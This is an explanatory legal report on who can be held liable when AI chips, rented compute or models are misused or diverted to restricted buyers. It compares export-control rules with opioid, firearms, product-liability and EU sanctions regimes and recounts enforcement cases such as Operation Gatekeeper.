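# Liability of Cloud Hosts, Resellers and Operators for Misuse of AI Chips and Models

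## Who is in the chain, and what can each be held liable for?

AI chips are processors built for the huge numbers of parallel calculations that train and run artificial intelligence models. Most people who use these chips never deal with the company that designed them, and many who use a model never deal with the company that trained it. A supply chain of distributors, data centres, cloud providers and resellers, often spread over several countries, connects makers to users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, restricts who may receive the most advanced chips, mainly to keep them from companies based in China. Separately, people injured by a product can sue firms in the chain for compensation. Liability is the legal duty to answer for a breach or an injury. Whether a firm is liable depends largely on what it supplied and what it knew about the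 buyer.

### The hardware chain

A chip designer such as Nvidia is at the top of the chain. It pays a foundry to manufacture its chips and sells them to server makers. The designer knows its direct customers but mostly has to take their word about everyone further down. It influences buyers mainly through its control of future supply. In November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Buyers who want more chips have a reason to comply with such a condition, but the chips they already have will keep working even if they don't.

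A server maker mounts the chips in servers and sells them by the rack. It sees the order, delivery address and payment, and it can refuse to ship the servers but loses control of them once they leave. A distributor that buys from the server maker knows the next buyer, whom the server maker may not know, but also loses control once it delivers the servers.

The data centre supplies the building, electricity, cooling and network connection. Some data centre companies also own the servers, while others only house tenants' machines. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), which describes a licensing programme that BIS has since withdrawn, lists five roles that different companies may fill at one site: owning the data centre, guarding it, owning the computers, running their logical security (roughly, who may log in) and using the computing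 power. A company that only houses the machines has a visitors' log and an electricity meter and can cut the power, but it may not know who is using the chips.

A cloud provider that offers infrastructure as a service (IaaS) rents out processors, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. The provider has at least billing records and basic technical data on how its hardware is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that a provider could probably learn to use this information to tell a large training run from everyday use of a finished model, and could measure how much computing power the job consumed, although the techniques still needed development. A provider cannot check what data went into a model without access to the customer's code and data. Unlike those who sold the hardware outright, however, it can close the customer's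 account.

The cloud reseller, the last company in the chain before the user, rents capacity in bulk and resells it. The provider sees only the reseller's account and does not know how many users are behind it. The reseller has the user's name and payment details and, if it asks, the name of the user's parent company.

### The model chain

A model developer trains a model and holds its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them and sell access to the model over the internet through an API. A developer that runs the model on its own servers receives the text of every request, while a chip seller receives no comparable information. The developer can also block an account immediately.

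Many customers come through a cloud marketplace, where a cloud company offers models from several developers under one contract and one bill. The cloud company deals with the customer, and its terms with the developer determine how much the developer learns about that customer. An API reseller buys access on its own account and passes on its customers' requests. Next is the operator, which here means the operator of an AI system, not of a data centre. It builds a product on the model, such as a coding tool or a customer-service assistant, and decides who may use it. The end user types the request.

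In both chains, each firm tends to know its neighbour and little beyond. Whoever runs a model receives the requests made to it, and so can see their content even when only a reseller knows who the customer is. A provider that rents out chips may know exactly who is paying and still be unable to see what the customer is computing. Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to pre-configured models from their definition of a compute provider, so their findings on visibility do not apply to the model chain.

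### Four things a customer can receive

| What the supplier provides | What the customer holds | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips or servers | A machine that works for whoever has it | Only by recovering the machine |
| Rented compute | Use of a machine somewhere else | Yes, by closing the account |
| Model weights | A file to copy and run at will | No, because copies remain |
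| API access | The model's answers | Future answers only |

Withdrawal is less complete than the table suggests. A customer who rents chips for three months can leave with a finished model. A customer with API access can use distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's answers so that it gains some of the same abilities. In either case, closing the account stops further use of the chips or API but doesn't recover the model the customer has already trained.

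US export law was developed for physical goods, and its terms still fit chips best. BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations apply to an "item", which BIS defines as "commodities, software, and technology", with no mention of services. Sending an item out of the United States is an export, and sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport. Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.16*, an in-country transfer occurs when an item passes to a new user or a new use within the same foreign country, so a server can be transferred without being moved.

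Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* explains that a transfer may need a licence because of the destination country, the end user or the end use, so a chip that most buyers in a country can receive without a licence may still need one for a particular buyer or purpose. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that may not receive items covered by the EAR without a licence. For advanced chips, BIS also considers corporate ownership. Here, a restricted customer is a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user or country other than the one declared.

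Rented compute fitted this scheme badly. BIS long advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider sent the user no commodity, software or technology (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that BIS treated the cloud customer, not the provider, as the exporter. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 is stricter about chips in data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power to restricted customers. But Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the same rule removed the specific control on the weights of the most advanced models.

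### What a firm can be made to answer for

BIS's *Part 764*, the chapter of the EAR on violations and sanctions, reserves criminal liability, the most serious kind, for those who act "willfully", which courts generally take to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A convicted individual can go to prison. BIS can impose civil fines without a criminal trial. It can also deny a firm its export privileges, which suspends its licences and forbids it to ship or receive items subject to the EAR. For a server maker whose products all contain US chips, a denial order could well be worse than the fine.

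None of these sanctions compensates the people injured by the misuse. Victims have to bring their own claims for damages and prove, among other things, that the defendant's conduct caused their loss.

Firms can also owe each other duties under contract. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* advises data centres that only house tenants' servers to ask for warranties of compliance with US law, indemnities, audit rights and a right to end the lease on breach. An indemnity lets the data centre recover its losses from the tenant, if the tenant is solvent and within reach of a court, but it is no defence against BIS. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warns that standard clauses and self-certification cannot by themselves outweigh other signs of a violation. It adds that customers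 in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them.

How much a firm must have known to be liable depends on the rule. Under strict liability, a firm that ships without a required licence commits a violation even if it honestly believed that it did not need one. Greenberg Traurig describe most export controls as working this way. According to Morgan Lewis, controls based on the type of item are strict, as is the ban on unlicensed dealings with a party on the Entity List, but many of the controls on end users and end uses require knowledge. This distinction matters to data centres and cloud providers because they may never ship anything, and so are more likely to face the rules that require knowledge.

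Negligence, the usual standard when a victim sues, is a failure to take the care that a reasonable firm would take. It also has a small place in export law. A firm that has made a statement to BIS must correct it after receiving information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact has changed.

BIS defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and it infers that awareness from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. Warning signs can therefore help show that a seller had knowledge. In guidance of May 2025, summarised by Morgan Lewis, BIS listed as a red flag a customer that rents out computing power and cannot or will not affirm that its users have their headquarters outside China. A seller that ships after getting that answer gives BIS evidence of knowledge.

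The knowledge requirement leaves a gap, because a provider that never received a fact is not treated as knowing it unless it avoided the fact on purpose. In 2023, when export controls did not cover the provision of cloud services, CSET considered how a hypothetical ban on US persons renting advanced chips to users in China would work. Cloud providers had no duty to collect their customers' locations, so under such a ban they would have been liable only if BIS later discovered that they had known a customer was in China. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap on the exporter's side. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS now expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which cover who its customers are and who owns them.

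Secondary liability covers people who did not commit the main wrong. If a distributor reexports servers without a licence, the distributor is the primary violator. BIS also forbids causing, aiding, inducing or permitting a violation, and conspiring in one. A further provision covers anyone who buys, stores, uses, finances or services an item knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. A data centre that plugs the servers in, or a bank that lends money against them, can break that rule without exporting anything. This provision expressly requires knowledge, while the one on causing and aiding does not specify a mental state. In private lawsuits, secondary liability means that the victim sues a firm for helping, causing or profiting from another person's wrong, rather than for the firm's own carelessness.

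### A barred customer and a harmful customer

Suppose a company in Singapore, owned by a parent in Beijing, obtains advanced chips without the required licence and uses them to build a translation tool. The violation is complete when the chips change hands, even though nobody is hurt, and the US government has the claim. Now suppose a local start-up with no tie to any restricted country rents the same chips, with every licence in order, and uses them to commit fraud. Nobody has supplied a barred recipient, so any liability the cloud provider has would be to the people who lost money, who would have to show what the provider should have noticed and done.

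The barred customer and the fraudster call for different evidence and different precautions, though public debate often calls both misuse. A supplier guards against the barred customer by checking identity and ownership before the deal. The fraudster would have passed those checks. Catching him requires some view of what he does afterwards, which a provider of rented chips mostly lacks.

End-use controls fall in between. They forbid supplying chips for certain purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so the customer's intended use makes the transfer unlawful. The violation is still the supply itself, and BIS can act even if no one has been harmed.

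### An invented chain

The following firms are imaginary, but the route is plausible. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that in the mid-2020s, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared to be free to rent them abroad, and that Malaysia and Singapore became top importers.

A US server maker sells servers worth $100 million to a distributor in Malaysia, which sells them to a data centre in Singapore. The data centre rents them to a reseller of computing power. The reseller's customer is a subsidiary of a Chinese AI company and is restricted because of its parent. The subsidiary also buys access to an AI model through a second reseller, which holds an account with the model's developer.

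The first sale is an export and the second a reexport. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that both destinations have required a licence for advanced chips since 19 November 2026, with an exception for certain buyers with US headquarters. Before that date, the only licence requirement for Malaysia as such was in a January 2025 rule that BIS had said it would not enforce. The same $100 million sale could therefore be routine in October and a strict-liability violation in December. The rental doesn't move any machines, but the new rule also covers a later change of use. Morrison Foerster note that it applies whether or not the firm now holding the chips took part in the original sale. Providing access to the model doesn't involve moving a machine or a file.

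The server maker has the most money at stake and the most to lose from a denial order, but it may never have heard of the subsidiary. The reseller of computing power knows the subsidiary by name and could find its parent with an ordinary ownership check, but it may be a small firm outside the United States with few assets. The data centre, which is between them in the supply chain, can turn the servers off on any day of the rental if it learns who is using them. On the model side, the developer can read the subsidiary's requests but doesn't know who sent them, while the second reseller does. Which of these firms could have stopped the transfer, and which would pay for it?

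## How does the law make sellers of other dangerous goods answer for their buyers?

Courts and regulators have long had to decide who is liable when dangerous goods pass through several firms before reaching the user. In the United States, the answer depends heavily on the goods. Every firm that sold a faulty ladder may have to compensate someone who falls from it, even if the firm did nothing wrong, whereas a federal statute protects most of the firms that sold a pistol. The European Union requires exporters of goods that the Russian military can use to include a ban on re-export to Russia in their contracts.

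### Defective products

In most US states, a person injured by a defective product can sue any business that sold it, from the manufacturer to the shop. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers whose legal summaries US courts often follow, set out the rule in 1965 in section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. The seller is liable even if it took all possible care and never dealt with the victim. The victim must prove that the product was defective when the seller parted with it and that the defect caused the injury. The defect may be a manufacturing fault in one ladder, a design that makes every ladder of that model unstable, or a missing warning.

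A shop may have to pay for a factory's mistake. In Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company (1964), the Supreme Court of California held a car dealer strictly liable alongside Ford. The court reasoned that the dealer may be the only firm the victim can reach, and that it can press the manufacturer to build safer cars. The two firms can then divide the cost between themselves, and the victim doesn't have to find out which was at fault.

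Many states have since narrowed this rule by exempting sellers that only passed the product on, though usually not when the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, gives distributors an incentive to keep records. A distributor can become liable if the victim cannot identify a responsible firm in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

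A product liability claim usually fails when someone else deliberately misused the product. One reason is that a product isn't defective just because people can do harm with it. After a gunman shot passengers on a Long Island commuter train in 1993, victims sued Olin, the maker of his bullets, which expand on impact. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in McCarthy v. Olin (1997) because the bullets had worked as designed.

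The other reason is causation. A victim must show proximate cause, a link between the defendant's conduct and the injury close enough to justify liability. A criminal's own decision can break that link. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the manufacturers of the ammonium nitrate in the bomb and lost in Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives (1998) because the appeals court treated the bombing as a separate cause.

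Blaming someone else's crime is no defence when the defendant should have guarded against that crime. A quarry that leaves dynamite in an unlocked shed, for example, cannot escape liability by blaming the thief. But the victim must still show that the seller had a duty to guard against that kind of misuse, and ordinary product law rarely imposes one.

### Prescription opioids

Congress did impose such a duty on the distributors that supply pharmacies with opioid painkillers. *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation* (Keenan, 2025), a federal appeals court opinion, describes the closed system created by the Controlled Substances Act. Every manufacturer, distributor, pharmacy and doctor must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and manufacturers and distributors may sell only to others who have registered. In this field, "diversion" means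 the movement of legally made drugs into illicit use.

A drug distributor must vet a pharmacy before accepting it as a customer. It must then run a system that detects suspicious orders, including those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from the normal pattern. It must report these orders to the DEA and may ship one only if an investigation shows that the drugs are unlikely to reach the illicit market.

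The duty to report suspicious orders is easily triggered, as the case of a wholesaler called Masters Pharmaceutical shows. In 2008 the DEA accused it of filling suspicious orders from rogue internet pharmacies. According to *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Pillard, 2017), the company paid $500,000 to settle and installed a computer program to hold unusual orders. The program held an order if it took a pharmacy above its highest monthly total of the past six months, or if its timing or frequency was unusual. Staff then had to ask the pharmacy for an explanation, verify it independently and check the pharmacy's records. Hundreds of times, they neither dispelled the suspicion nor reported the order. Sometimes they deleted a held order, or reduced it until it no longer triggered the hold.

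An administrative judge thought Masters had to report only orders it found likely to end in diversion. The DEA's acting head disagreed, because a suspicion requires far less evidence than a likelihood, and revoked the company's registration, without which it could not sell controlled drugs. The appeals court upheld that decision on 30 June 2017. Failing to report the orders was enough for revocation, so the DEA did not have to prove that anyone had been harmed or that Masters should have refused the orders.

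Thousands of state and local governments sued the much larger distributors for money. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reports that AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), Cardinal Health and McKesson agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle. The settlement also required the three companies to pool their data in a clearinghouse, which makes it harder for a pharmacy to hide how much it is ordering by splitting its orders between them.

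The city of Huntington, West Virginia, and surrounding Cabell County stayed out of the settlement in the hope of recovering more. They wanted about $2.5 billion for a programme of at least 15 years to prevent and treat addiction. They sued for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the general public shares, such as public health. A government that brings such a claim must prove that the distributors acted unreasonably and were a proximate cause of the harm, but it doesn't have to match particular pills to particular victims.

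The trial evidence that Keenan sets out showed that a distributor could run a monitoring system and still ship most of what pharmacies ordered. Each company set its own monthly limits for its customers. AmerisourceBergen set a pharmacy's limit at three times its average over the previous four months, so a pharmacy that had averaged 10,000 pills a month could order 30,000 without review. If it then ordered 29,000 a month for four months and the company recalculated, the limit would rise to 87,000.

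The distributors also often raised the limit when a pharmacy came close to it. An AmerisourceBergen employee told some pharmacies that they were nearing their limits and could request an increase, so that the company would not have to report a batch of orders to the DEA. Between 2007 and 2011 the company logged 775 orders above the limit from one pharmacy in Cabell County and reported 16 of them. Raising the limits did not in itself break any DEA regulation.

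District Judge David Faber nevertheless ruled for the distributors in 2022. He held that the Act required them only to avoid supplying pharmacies that were practically part of the illicit market. He also found that doctors who overprescribed, pharmacists who filled the prescriptions and people who diverted the pills had broken the chain of causation.

The appeals court vacated that judgment on 28 October 2025. It held that the distributors had to screen every order, and that Judge Faber should have asked whether they could foresee what doctors, pharmacists and diverters would do. There was evidence that they could. The top 1% of prescribers in Cabell County accounted for more than 40% of the opioid pills in a given year, and the distributors had access to data that would have identified those prescribers.

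The case went back to Judge Faber, who ruled for the distributors again on 18 November 2026. He explained that distributors saw bulk orders, not prescriptions, and that doctors acting mostly in good faith had driven the volume, and he asked how filling such orders could be unreasonable (Jenkins, 2026, *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*). He also found that the county had not proved diversion while the drugs were under the distributors' control (Varona, 2026, *Opioid Sellers Prevail Again In W.Va. After 4th Circ. Reversal*). If that is the test, a distributor is liable for thefts from its own warehouse but hardly ever for what happens after delivery, even though the reporting duty covers orders from pharmacies. The plaintiffs have said they will appeal.

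Baltimore initially won its case against McKesson and Cencora. The jury awarded it $266 million, which the trial judge reduced to $153 million. On 24 April 2026 Maryland's highest court vacated the award, citing its own recent decision that sharply limited public nuisance claims over opioids, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Maryland Supreme Court vacates Baltimore’s $153 million opioid verdict, sends case back*. As of late November 2026, neither Huntington nor Baltimore had an award it could collect from the distributors it took to trial. The $21 billion came from companies that settled before they knew how these appeals would go. Companies will evidently agree to pay a great deal when their liability is uncertain, but it is less clear that the courts would have ordered them to pay it.

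### Firearms

Gun dealers also need a federal licence, though private individuals who only occasionally sell a gun do not. Dealers must run background checks, record each sale and report anyone who buys two or more handguns within any period of five business days. But unlike drug distributors, they have no general duty to screen every order for signs of diversion.

A victim can sometimes sue the seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a dangerous object to someone the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. In 2012 a Missouri mother called a gun shop and asked it not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter one anyway, and she killed her father with it. Missouri's Supreme Court let the mother's claim proceed in Delana v. CED Sales (2016), and the shop later settled for $2.2 million. The case was unusually strong because the mother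 had warned the shop about a named customer, and a manufacturer that sells to wholesalers will almost never have such a warning.

From the late 1990s, cities tried to reach the manufacturers with public nuisance suits. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over other people's criminal misuse of their products. The main exceptions are:

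- claims against a seller for negligent entrustment, or for negligence that consists in breaking a safety law;
- claims for a defect in the gun, although not if someone fired it in a deliberate crime;
- claims that a maker or seller knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns and so caused the injury, known as the predicate exception.

Families of children and staff murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School sued Remington, whose rifle the killer had used, under the predicate exception. They argued that its advertising broke Connecticut's law on unfair trade practices. The state's highest court let the claim proceed in 2019. By then Remington had been through one bankruptcy, and a second followed in 2020. Its insurers agreed in 2022 to pay $73 million.

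In 2021 Mexico's government tried to use the same exception on a much larger scale, suing seven US manufacturers and a distributor over guns that traffickers had carried to Mexican drug cartels. It argued that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales by American dealers, and so had knowingly broken the law. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos on 5 June 2025.

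Justice Elena Kagan wrote in the opinion that aiding and abetting requires more than knowing that some buyers will commit crimes. The defendant must take part in the crime and want it to succeed. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped bring about. It alleged that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were breaking the law. But the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, not to the dealers, and the complaint did not show that they knew which dealers were breaking the law.

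Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had failed to restrict how dealers sold their guns, for example by banning bulk sales. Kagan treated this as a failure to act, which does not normally amount to aiding and abetting when the defendant has no separate duty to act. The companies' military-style rifles and Spanish-named pistols did not help Mexico's case either, because law-abiding Americans buy those guns too.

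In Direct Sales v. United States (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a mail-order drug wholesaler's conviction for conspiracy. The company had sold one small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than his patients could have needed. It had years of orders from this one identifiable customer and had offered discounts to encourage him to buy in quantity. Mexico seems to have lacked comparable evidence against the manufacturers, which had two layers of independent firms between themselves and the traffickers. Where the test is knowledge and participation, such layers protect the company at the top, whether or not it put them there for that purpose.

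### Goods useful to the Russian military

To stop intermediaries from passing certain goods on to Russia, the EU requires exporters to forbid their buyers by contract from re-exporting them to Russia or for use in Russia. This requirement, in Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014, has applied since 20 March 2024. It covers aviation goods, firearms and "common high priority items", which are mostly electronic parts that Ukraine has found in Russian weapons. Sales to certain partner countries, such as the United States and Japan, are exempt.

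The exporter breaks the law if it leaves the clause out. It must also include adequate remedies in the contract, and must tell its national authority once it learns that the buyer has broken the promise. The European Commission's suggested wording lets the exporter end the contract and claim a penalty. It also obliges the buyer to use best efforts to stop resellers further down the chain from defeating the ban.

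Suppose a German company sells microchips to a distributor in Turkey, which sells them to a new trading firm in Kyrgyzstan, which ships them to Moscow. If the German company finds out, it has a contractual claim against the Turkish distributor but not against the Kyrgyz firm, with which it has no contract. It may be reluctant to investigate, since finding a breach means reporting a customer and losing the business. The clause is easy to include, and including it lets the company show that it did what Article 12g required.

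A Kyiv School of Economics study published in January 2024, before the clause became compulsory, estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the sanctions. The study counted goods from all countries, including many made by Chinese companies, so the figure does not measure leakage from the EU alone.

Diversion continued after March 2024. In its nineteenth sanctions package, adopted in October 2025, the EU added 45 companies to its list of those supporting Russia's military industry. Seventeen were outside Russia, including twelve in mainland China and Hong Kong. That month President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that the weapons Russia had used in a single night's attack contained more than 100,000 foreign-made parts. Some of those parts could have been years old, and many would have come from outside the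 EU. A promise from the first buyer was therefore not enough to stop diversion, though these figures don't show how much worse it would have been without the clause.

### The conditions for liability along a chain

Holding suppliers liable for misuse further down the supply chain seems to work best when the goods can be counted and traced, a few wholesalers handle them, sellers need a licence that the state can withdraw, misuse can be detected from orders, and sellers have enough money to pay. Opioids come closest to meeting these conditions, yet huge numbers of pills still reached Huntington, West Virginia.

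Pills are easy to count, and the DEA kept a database of their movements. But the agency had too few people to scrutinise every registered firm, so it relied on distributors to police themselves. Federal agents can usually use a gun's serial number to find its first retail buyer, but they often can't trace it further because many private resales leave no federal record. Ordinary microchips are even harder to trace. Customs data can show that exports to Kyrgyzstan have jumped, but not which chips went on to Russia. In product liability, the victim generally has the broken product and may be able to trace it back through the supply chain with a receipt or batch number.

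Supervision is easier when there are few wholesalers. The three largest opioid distributors had 90% of the national market, so a settlement with them could change how most of the country's pharmacies bought opioids. Before the clearinghouse, though, each distributor mainly saw its own share of a pharmacy's orders. Gun dealers and smugglers are harder to supervise, because there are tens of thousands of licensed dealers, and a smuggler whose trading company is put on an EU sanctions list can register another. The number of sellers matters less when a product is faulty, because the victim needs only one solvent seller to pay compensation.

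The DEA put Masters out of the controlled-drugs business by withdrawing its licence, but it could hardly do the same to McKesson, which supplied a large part of the country's hospitals. In 2017 McKesson paid $150 million for failing to report suspicious orders and suspended sales of controlled drugs from four of its warehouses, but the company stayed in business. Federal officials can also revoke a gun dealer's licence, but only for wilful violations. Regulators cannot use this penalty against sellers that have no licence from them, such as most sellers of ladders or, in the EU's case, a trading firm in Kyrgyzstan.

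Sellers can detect misuse from orders only if they have a reliable idea of what is normal. As doctors across the country prescribed more opioids, growing orders began to look normal, and limits based on past purchases rose with them. Judge Faber accepted the increase in prescribing as the explanation for the volume. A straw buyer, who buys a gun for someone barred from owning one, may need just one purchase, which looks like any other. An electronics exporter sees its own sales to Turkey or Kyrgyzstan but not the national total, where the surge shows up. When the problem is a defective product, there is no suspicious order to detect.

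A judgment is worth having only if the defendant can pay it. The opioid distributors could pay billions over many years, but Remington could not have paid the Sandy Hook families without its insurers. Product law lets a victim sue the shop when the manufacturer is bankrupt. Strict liability is most useful here, because the victim can recover money from the shop even though it did nothing wrong. The EU's clause has the opposite effect. The German exporter in the example has money, but it met its duty under Article 12g by including the clause, and the firm that sent the chips to Moscow may have few assets.

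## Who is punished when AI chips are diverted?

The German exporter in the last example met most of its EU obligations by putting the right clause in its contract. Under US rules, by contrast, an advanced chip remains subject to the EAR however many times it is resold and in whatever country, so BIS can in principle pursue everyone from the manufacturer to the last buyer. As of early December 2026, however, the people facing prison for diverting AI chips were mostly brokers, owners of small trading companies and a few employees of a server maker. Large corporate penalties had instead gone to makers of network equipment, hard drives, chip-making machines and design software. Prosecutors had not charged Nvidia or Supermicro, the company whose servers feature in the largest smuggling case.

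### How the rules follow a chip

A server that didn't need a licence for export to Malaysia may still need one for reexport to Vietnam or transfer to another company in Kuala Lumpur. If the server was bound for China all along and only passed through Malaysia, the EAR treat the first shipment as an export to China. In principle, even a deceived US exporter can then be in breach, because the licence requirement for China doesn't depend on what the exporter believed.

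The rules also cover chips that have never been in the United States. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of Nvidia's chips. A foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. Whatever its US content, it may also fall under the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods made with certain US technology, software or factory equipment. A version of this rule for advanced chips applies worldwide, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains.

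Misreading the foreign direct product rule can be expensive. The hard drive maker Seagate kept selling foreign-made drives to the Chinese company Huawei after BIS extended the rule to Huawei in 2020. Seagate had concluded that the rule didn't cover its drives. In 2023 it paid $300 million over the sales.

The ban on knowingly dealing in unlawfully exported items has no expiry date, so a data centre that learns its servers were exported unlawfully needs permission from BIS to keep running or repairing them. In May 2025 BIS warned that this ban could apply to anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, which it believed Huawei had probably designed or produced in breach of US controls.

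### What the government has to prove

In Iran Air v. Kugelman (1993), a case under an earlier export statute, a federal appeals court accepted strict liability for civil penalties. A company's state of mind still affects how much it pays. If a clerk misreads the Entity List and ships a server to a listed company, the employer is in breach, but BIS would normally treat the mistake more leniently than a deliberate sale.

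A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, but prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant knew which regulation they were breaking. The usual evidence that someone knew the shipment was illegal is forged customer documents, relabelled boxes and messages about hiding the destination.

A US company can be criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work if they acted at least partly for its benefit, even if its board did not approve. Prosecutors can therefore charge a company whose sales staff knowingly supply a smuggler, although they can choose to charge only the staff.

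BIS can also penalise a company for "causing" another firm's violation. For example, a German engineering company that arranges for a supplier in Shanghai to deliver US-made valves to a listed factory nearby has brought about the transfer, even though it never owned the valves. The provision also covers "permitting" a violation, though a firm probably cannot permit a sale it neither knew about nor could stop.

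### Warning signs

Under BIS's longstanding guidance, an exporter can generally rely on what a customer says unless there is a warning sign, or "red flag". The exporter must then ask questions, and if the answers don't explain the red flag, it should refuse the sale or apply for a licence. Exporters must not try to stay ignorant of problems by discouraging customers from giving them information.

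On 13 May 2025 BIS published guidance on warning signs specific to AI chips. Besides the rental companies that cannot say where their users are based, it warned about:

- customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the United States first restricted sales of them to China, and began to receive them afterwards;
- data centres that cannot confirm they have enough electricity, cooling and space to run the servers they have ordered.

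BIS also advised sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated and who owned it. These checks take little effort and are useful against shell companies, which can forge an end-user certificate more easily than they can show that they have a building with several megawatts of power.

The guidance created no new offence. A warning sign is evidence of knowledge only if the seller sees it, and a server maker that sells to a distributor may never learn which data centre is getting the servers, let alone how much electricity it has.

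### Penalties and credit for owning up

The maximum civil fine for each violation is about $374,000 (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The server maker in the invented chain, which sold $100 million of servers, could face a fine of up to $200 million. A criminal conviction carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

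BIS reduces the fine for companies that report their own violations. Under its penalty guidelines, as revised in 2024, the starting point depends on whether the company came forward and whether the violation was "egregious", a label for the most serious cases, such as deliberate ones. For an unlicensed shipment worth $10 million, the calculation starts from these amounts:

| | Company disclosed it voluntarily | BIS found out another way |
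|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violation | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million |
| Egregious violation | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure for factors such as cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance programme. Reporting to BIS does not bind the Justice Department, so a company that wants to avoid prosecution has to report to both. Disclosure is therefore risky for a company that has uncovered deliberate smuggling by its own staff.

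In April 2018 BIS denied export privileges to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. The company lost access to US components and halted its main operations within weeks. The US government lifted the order that July, after President Trump personally intervened and ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. The government will find it difficult to use a sanction that can close a large company when it or its allies would rather keep that company open.

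### Suppliers that settled

In February 2026 Applied Materials, a US company that makes machines for chip factories, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping equipment without licences to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. Applied sent the equipment from the United States to its South Korean subsidiary, which did further work on it and shipped it to SMIC. The penalty was the maximum allowed, twice the shipments' value of about $126 million. Applied reported that the Justice Department had closed its own investigation without taking action.

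Cadence, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, also faced criminal charges. Its employees in China had supplied the National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List, using another name for the university. The cover name gave prosecutors evidence that the employees knew who the customer was. The sales brought in about $45 million. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and to pay more than $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties.

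The other two settlements show that a supplier can be liable without selling directly to the final user. Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip factories, agreed to pay $1.5 million for causing in-country transfers in China. Coastal PVA, a small US supplier of materials for cleaning silicon wafers, settled a case about sales through distributors. That case may have cost Coastal PVA very little, because BIS suspended the penalty and the company has to pay only if it breaks the terms of the settlement.

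None of these four companies was accused of smuggling AI chips. Applied and Cadence had also dealt, through their own subsidiaries, with recognisable customers on a public list. A chip or server maker is much harder to penalise when its product reaches China through intermediaries it does not know.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The US attorney in Houston said the first convictions for diverting AI chips came from an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, who lived near the city, owned a company called Hao Global that had been inactive since he founded it in 2014. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that the company, working from a vacant office suite, began buying Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from a North Carolina supplier in October 2024.

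Over seven months, Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips. He acknowledged in writing that they had to stay in the United States unless the government licensed their export. In November 2024 he travelled to North Carolina to inspect the first order. Less than two weeks later the shipment left for Singapore, described in the paperwork as computer servers, and then went to Hong Kong.

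The money for the chips came largely from China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Hsu received more than $50 million in wire transfers from people and companies with ties to the country. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth of chips got through and said they had stopped roughly $100 million more. Hsu and Hao Global both pleaded guilty to smuggling. A judge was due to sentence Hsu on 18 February 2026.

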